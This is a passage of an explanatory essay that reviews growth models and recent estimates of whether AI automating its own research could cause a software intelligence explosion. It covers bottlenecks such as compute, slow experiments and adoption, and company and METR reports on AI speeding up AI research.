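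In the first future, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do everything or people always have to do 3% of tasks. But the loop strength of 0.95 is so close to 1 that, with population growing by 1% a year, growth would approach 19% a year in the very long run. A slightly higher estimate would make it explosive. We can't tell from the model whether growth would eventually explode, but it would probably speed up slowly either way.

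Jones (2026), in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reports a later run in which growth in the fast future reaches 13% instead of almost 10%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that this figure, which it dates to 2040, is still too low. The blog's author expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

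If σ is 0.3 and wages keep a constant share of income, the formula for the ceiling implies that growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about ten times the average pace since 1950. The formula doesn't rule this out, but it would mean automating hospitals, building sites and courtrooms at that rate, as well as offices.

We can't tell from the historical data whether AI will reach such a pace, because people invented all the machines in those data. Even the fast future only extends the computer industry's record to everything else. It also starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual long-run rate, so it is more a thought experiment about a different economy than a forecast for this one.

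Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, concludes from the essay that AI will add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. Jones is less definite. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but that most of the gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

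### How the bottlenecks could give way

Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result. In their simulation, which they fitted to recent trends in AI progress, machines do all software research but only 5% of research tasks in other fields, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

Their technological loop between fields can start an acceleration that no single field could sustain. Suppose research on software and research on chips each have a loop strength of 0.6. Neither can accelerate alone. But if the two advance together, and an advance in either field helps the other as much as it helps its own, the combined strength is 1.2 and both accelerate. The economic loop strengthens the acceleration further. Measuring one field at a time would miss the effects of both loops.

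Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's model gives a precise condition for "fast enough" in AI research. Each advance reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises the ceiling, but it also makes the next idea harder to find. For an explosion, the ceiling has to rise faster than the difficulty. If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, the human-only share must fall by more than 29% each time the technology level doubles.

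That isn't sufficient, because a fixed stock of chips does less at each task when a company spreads it over more tasks. The machines must also become more efficient. If they do, progress can accelerate without ever reaching full automation, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's model has much the same loop and also explodes when the loop is strong enough. The main disagreement is over how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and theory can't settle it. The six-year figure is particularly fragile because it assumes that machines already do all software research, including whatever parts turn out to be hardest.

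Companies also have a reason to remove weak links. Jones points out in his slides that scarce inputs earn high returns. If the only thing delaying a billion-dollar product is a task that ten people know how to do, those people will be very well paid, and automating the task will be very profitable. Companies should therefore automate the last tasks sooner than they would if they chose tasks at random. This incentive doesn't help when a person has to do the task, for example because the law requires a doctor to sign a form.

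### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI research needs computing power as well as thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power used to run AI researchers, run experiments and train new models. Any of these could run short, as could data or human labour. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may have to wait to test their ideas on the same few machines.

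Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well researchers can replace computing power. Their σ measures substitution between these two inputs, not between research tasks. If σ is above 1, better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and a software intelligence explosion is possible when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping because the supply of computing power is fixed. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. In that case, human researchers alone would be enough for an explosion.

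Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could estimate σ from how the companies changed their mix of computing power and researchers. They got 2.58 with one method and −0.10 with another. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean researchers can't replace computing power at all.

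The two methods give different results because the first measures computing power, while the second measures how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest current models.

Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and a company responds by buying a hundred times as much of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace people with computing power, and σ is 2. But suppose its largest models now also take a hundred times as much computing power to train. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before relative to pay, and the company still runs the same number of them per researcher. If we count experiments instead of computing power, the same purchases give a σ of 0, and the company seems unable to do without experiments even when they get much more expensive.

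The right method therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest model. If researchers can learn most of what they need from models a thousandth of the size, computing power limits progress less. Artificial researchers might also be better than people at designing small experiments and predicting large-scale results from them. Whitfill and Wu's main analysis assumes they would not be.

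Their data can't settle the question. They have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate were right, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

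### Experiments that take a fixed time

Outside computing, an experiment can take years no matter how intelligent the person or machine that designed it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Cells divide at their own speed, particle physicists need data from accelerators that take years to build, and chaotic systems remain unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Laws and people's habits also slow progress.

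Despite these limits, Amodei expected AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He argued that intelligence would gradually find ways around the obstacles, such as faster laboratory methods. He also thought clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. Regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in about nine months.

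The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on about a quarter as many patients. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later still takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Finding such signs might be one of the most valuable things a machine inventor could do.

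A fixed waiting time limits progress mainly when each project needs the results of the one before. Suppose a new medicine takes four years of thinking and eight years of testing. Machines that think instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight, only a third less. But a thousand times as many inventors could develop a thousand times as many medicines during those eight years, if there were enough laboratories and volunteers.

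AI research has such sequences too, since developers use the results of one training run to plan the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay the feedback loop. Ten thousand teams could start three-month training runs today and learn ten thousand things by the end, but none could use those results to design the runs they had already started. The wait for results sets a minimum for the kind of generation time Ord describes. λ could therefore also be much lower for a large number of machine researchers added suddenly than for a human research community that grew over decades.

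### Getting inventions into use

An invention raises productivity only when people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that widespread use takes decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around electricity and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

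Self-driving cars are a recent example. Jones notes in the slides that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

The argument that slow adoption limits progress is strong for productivity across the economy but weaker for AI efficiency, because AI companies can use their own improvements straight away. Slow adoption would still reduce the revenue that funds research and delay any improvement that depends on experience with real users. But it would not stop AI companies from using AI to improve AI, so the technology could change very fast inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

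Even in software, where adoption should be easiest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Weak links would produce such a gap. If σ were 0.5, the two figures would be consistent with coding making up about 36% of the work behind a release. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by at most 56% unless programmers moved to the other tasks.

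The gap could also arise because each release contains more new features, or because much of the additional code is worthless. The 180% figure is the largest effect, so it exaggerates the gap if most programmers saw less. The finding is good evidence that coding activity overstates progress, but it doesn't identify which step is the bottleneck. That step might be deciding what to build, testing it, or getting colleagues to agree.

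Competition could also keep companies from attempting some inventions. Bazzichi and colleagues model companies that choose between combining similar ideas, which is fairly safe, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but more rewarding. AI makes distant combinations easier, so companies at first become more ambitious. But AI also helps rivals replace a successful product sooner, the problem Aghion and colleagues raised. In some versions of the model, once machines do enough of the research, companies go back to small, safe steps.

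The evidence on real research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive. But after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

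### Which limits apply to people too

A ten-year trial takes ten years whether a person or a machine thought of the drug. Factories also take just as long to reorganise, and both kinds of inventor need land, energy and customers. These limits give no reason to prefer human inventors, but they make the two kinds more alike, because thinking faster saves less time when thinking is a smaller part of the project. If a project takes a person nine years of thought and one year of testing, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes in about one year instead of ten, and one that thinks a million times as fast finishes barely sooner.

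The ceiling formula differs in applying only to machines that can't do everything. If the number of human researchers rose 100-fold, every task would have 100 times as many people, and research output could rise 100-fold before accounting for duplicated work. An unlimited number of machines that do half of the tasks can raise output only fourfold when σ is 0.5. Until machines can do nearly all of the work, a large enough increase in human researchers would therefore achieve more than any number of machines, although no country could find that many researchers.

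Computing power also limits human and artificial researchers differently. Humans who research AI need chips only for their experiments. Artificial researchers also need chips to think, so with a fixed supply, a company that runs more of them has less computing power left for testing their ideas. They face this limit in every field, including those where people need little computing power to do their work.

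So there is good evidence that machine inventors would shift scarcity to other inputs rather than end it, but the consequences depend on which inputs become scarce. If they are chips and laboratories, higher output can pay for more of them and the economic loop keeps working, though at the speed of construction rather than software. If progress instead has to wait ten years for a trial to end, or depends on a judgement that only people are allowed to make, higher output cannot shorten the wait or supply more of that judgement.

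## 2023 to 2026: measuring whether AI research speeds itself up

Self-sustaining acceleration driven by machines should appear first in AI research, because AI companies can use their own improvements straight away. Several groups have tried to measure this feedback loop, and they disagree about whether it is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

### Loop strength from two growth rates

Charles Jones's formula for steady growth, g = λ × n ÷ β, makes the measurement possible. Dividing both sides by n, the growth rate of research effort, gives

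g ÷ n = λ/β

When AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips, the inventor response θ is 1, so the loop strength equals λ/β. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, the loop strength would be 1.5.

Researchers can already use data from human research to estimate whether AI research would accelerate once machines ran it. This method assumes that the remaining ideas would be about as hard for machines to find as for people.

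Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One artificial researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

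Eth and Davidson collected estimates of loop strength from several kinds of software, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They put more weight on image recognition than on the rest because it is closest to today's leading AI systems. The last row is a very rough estimate that divides a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

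They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better ways of using a trained model, and of running it faster, might double the estimate, and entirely new abilities might double it again, which brings their range to between 1 and 4. However, all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. More chips allowed more experiments, and each larger scale of training may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for yet. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips is fixed. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the data that Whitfill and Wu collected aren't enough to determine how far better thinking could replace the missing experiments.

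Even with a loop strength below 1, software could still improve very quickly for a year. If software is doubling every month when machines take over AI research, then at a strength of 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. At a strength of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in less than three months.

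The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues shows that many prominent researchers now take an explosion seriously. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that automating AI research could compress years of advances into months, but they don't forecast that it will. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a loop strength of 1.39.

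A λ above 1 seems high for identical copies of one system. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, the loop strength would be 0.99, although a different λ would probably have changed the estimate of β.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli questions this assumption, using Alec Radford as an example. Tadepalli's model instead tracks two properties of AI systems, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a system does per unit of computing power on the research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

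Efficiency can't make up for tasks that still need people, and capability alone only spreads the same chips over more tasks, so an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must be above 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

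The elasticity of substitution, σ, appears because the ceiling on research output rises faster than the human-only share shrinks.

AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough to offset the next doubling requiring twice as much research.

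Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. His estimate has four parts:

1. The time horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
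2. The human completion times for METR's 96 tasks suggest how work divides between short and long tasks. On that evidence, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people.
3. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in the horizon. More computing power accounts for the rest, and Tadepalli leaves it out because chips are fixed in a software intelligence explosion.
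4. He sets σ at 0.61, a value from an earlier model by Epoch AI.

Together these give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold. But the 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published range for each input. The efficiency and capability returns were both above 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% "is not the probability" of an explosion, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. The finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations is better supported.

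### How fast is AI getting more efficient?

Efficiency growth matters more than anything else in Tadepalli's model. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of this growth differ enormously. The table divides each estimate by the same growth in research staff. Tadepalli combines the first four, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the last.

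| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, counting all gains | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Language models, counting every kind of software improvement | 10-fold | 2.7 |

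Running cost is the right measure here because it determines how many artificial researchers a given stock of chips can support. But that estimate comes from a small set of freely available models over about a year and a half.

The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed all but about 2.6-fold of it to changes that help more as training runs get larger. If running costs follow the same pattern, much of the past gain depended on companies buying more chips, and a feedback loop running on a fixed number of chips would be far weaker than we would expect from the historical figures.

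The model also leaves out two of the main uses of chips, training new models and testing ideas. It counts only the chips used to run artificial researchers. Both returns could therefore be above 1 without causing an explosion, if researchers had to wait months for experiments. In the model, some tasks always need people, so it doesn't describe fully automated research either.

Tadepalli's objection about Radford also applies, on a smaller scale, to his own model. The model would count a system that chose research directions better than any person only as doing more of that task, so within each task, enough mediocre work still equals excellent work. He accepts this as more plausible for one task than for research as a whole, but it may be least plausible for choosing a direction. Ranking tasks by length adds to the problem, because a good choice might take a minute and still be the hardest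 part of the job.

### Two lower estimates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, examines the loop one step at a time. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

- Research makes software more efficient. Efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of research brings about one doubling of efficiency.
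- More efficient software makes AI more capable. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- More capable AI makes research more productive. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, the economists estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since companies began using coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by about half instead of doubling it, and the loop strength is about 0.6. The economists think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

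The 9% depends on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, which were 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey and about 4 times at Anthropic. The other steps are also uncertain. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, and everything else stays the same, the required gain falls to about 7% and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may be growing faster than the economists assume, which would lower the return on it. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

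The futurist Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, concludes that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases this on diminishing returns at every step, which he thinks would remain even if machines did all the research. He also cites OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Without help, its systems succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, while a leading model in METR's tests reached that rate on tasks of up to three hours. Research tasks at OpenAI are evidently much harder for AI than test tasks of the same length.

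### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Loop strength | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 0.5 to 2 | machines do all AI research, with chips fixed |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | machines do all AI research |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (the weaker return) | machines take over more and more tasks, with chips fixed |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | about 0.6 | how much a small improvement in today's AI helps research |
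| Naam | about 0.1 to 0.2 | how much smarter AI gets, on current data |

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Cunningham and his co-authors ask what one more point of capability adds now, while people still do essential parts of the work. Tadepalli's returns apply to where the loop is heading as the human share of tasks approaches zero. The two results are compatible because the loop could have a strength of 0.6 today and pass 1 later.

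Naam's result conflicts with Tadepalli's, mainly, it seems, because they count different things as progress. For Tadepalli, halving the cost of running an AI system doubles the number of artificial researchers, and all of them add to research. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents solves many problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. In the idea production equation, that would mean a very low λ. He extrapolates to a billion agents from experiments with up to about a hundred. Such experiments may understate what a research community can do, because its members work on different problems and build on each other's solutions over years.

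Tadepalli and Naam also use different evidence about tasks. Tadepalli's capability return depends only on how fast the time horizon grows, so it would be the same even if the horizon were 16 times shorter in real research than in tests, as Naam's comparison suggests. But Naam also notes that OpenAI's results for July were about the same as the average for the first seven months of 2026. If capability on real research tasks has stopped improving, Tadepalli's capability return is close to zero. The results could also be flat because researchers gave the systems harder tasks as they got better. According to OpenAI's report, its researchers delegated more complex work over time, which makes the flat trend hard to interpret.

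Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but every estimate in the table already allows for rising difficulty.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Companies' claims are hard to compare partly because "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. According to METR, some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and others only for research done without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term in the last sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

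Anthropic has published the measure closest to Tadepalli's share of tasks. As Tadepalli describes, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's work on its models into 378 categories, weighted each category by staff time, and rated how far AI had taken it over. By Anthropic's count, its AI system Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

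Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't check where it drew the line between collaborating and leading. A task that Claude leads can still be a bottleneck if a person has to check every result.

Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is evidence about the size of the speed-up so far, but it doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. A loop could pass the threshold before the pace doubled, and a one-off improvement in research tools could double the pace without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

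OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's figure of 15 minutes is much shorter because it counts only tasks that the system finished without help. A person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs such help can still save researchers a lot of time, but it can't keep a self-improvement loop running on its own.

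Other figures from OpenAI measure how much its researchers use AI. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of a human researcher. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the typical researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Neither figure measures how much useful research the company got for its money. If progress doesn't speed up in proportion, higher spending lowers the measured return on research, so these figures could turn out to be evidence that the loop is weaker.

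The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a later report for which METR examined Anthropic's unpublished data. According to the main findings, as quoted by Noahpinion, AI progress accelerated in late 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. However, METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index, which outsiders can't check, and Naam had seen no acceleration in public data.

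Even if METR is right, the loop may not sustain itself. With a strength of 0.6, each 1% of extra research effort from outside leads to another 0.6% through the loop, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. In the long run, AI would progress 2.5 times as fast while companies kept adding people and chips, but progress would slow if they stopped.

### How soon anyone could tell

Even perfect data might give little warning. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every advance in AI research as it happens and must decide whether advances are arriving at a constant or increasing rate. Suppose each advance improves software by 10%, software initially doubles about every four and a half months, and loop strength is 1.39, the figure from Chan and colleagues. Li and colleagues' formula implies that the observer needs about 29 advances to keep the chance of error to 5%. By then, software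 would be about 16 times as good, and about 11 of the 17 months before the model reaches infinity would have passed.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Any fixed delay before an advance comes into use removes the infinity, in line with Ord's argument about generation time. Real observers also see much less than the imaginary one, since they have only papers, products and the figures companies choose to release.

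*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore lists data that companies could share without revealing how they build their systems. The main items are how fast efficiency is growing, how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could also give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest instead asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' guesses would be weak evidence, but they would address the question that existing data don't answer.

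### What AI research can show about other fields

AI research is an unusually favourable field for machine inventors. Many experiments need only a computer, companies can often check the results quickly, and better software directly increases the number of researchers. If the feedback loop can't sustain itself there, it is unlikely to do so in fields such as medicine, where experiments are slow and a discovery doesn't produce more inventors. We could infer much less about those fields from a strong loop in AI research. They would gain cheap artificial researchers, but their ideas could be harder to find and their experiments would take as long as before.

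AI systems that can do AI research might not be good at other kinds of work. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise economic output. For example, a company could get rapidly better at making its programs run faster while its systems learned little about managing a hospital, because good data on hospital management are scarce. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

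The same problem can occur within AI research. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of a system, efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up and then stall, but the speedup could look just like the start of an explosion. The economists expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new type of model.

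The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. In the argument that Noahpinion summarises, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later. He thinks both fields have many easy discoveries left that AI could find through persistent searching. The comparison is fair for the parts of AI research where a quick test shows whether an idea works. It is weaker for ideas that a company can test only with a large training run, because checking a proof doesn't require a data centre.

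Growth figures also can't show whether machines have ideas that people couldn't have. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* contrasts a car that goes from 200 to 300 miles per hour with one that learns to fly. Automated research might speed up the familiar kind of AI progress, or it might change what AI is, and either could raise efficiency. Telling them apart would require examining the ideas themselves, and the evidence so far is mixed. In work that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found that AI systems were weak at judging which ideas were worth pursuing and at carrying them out.
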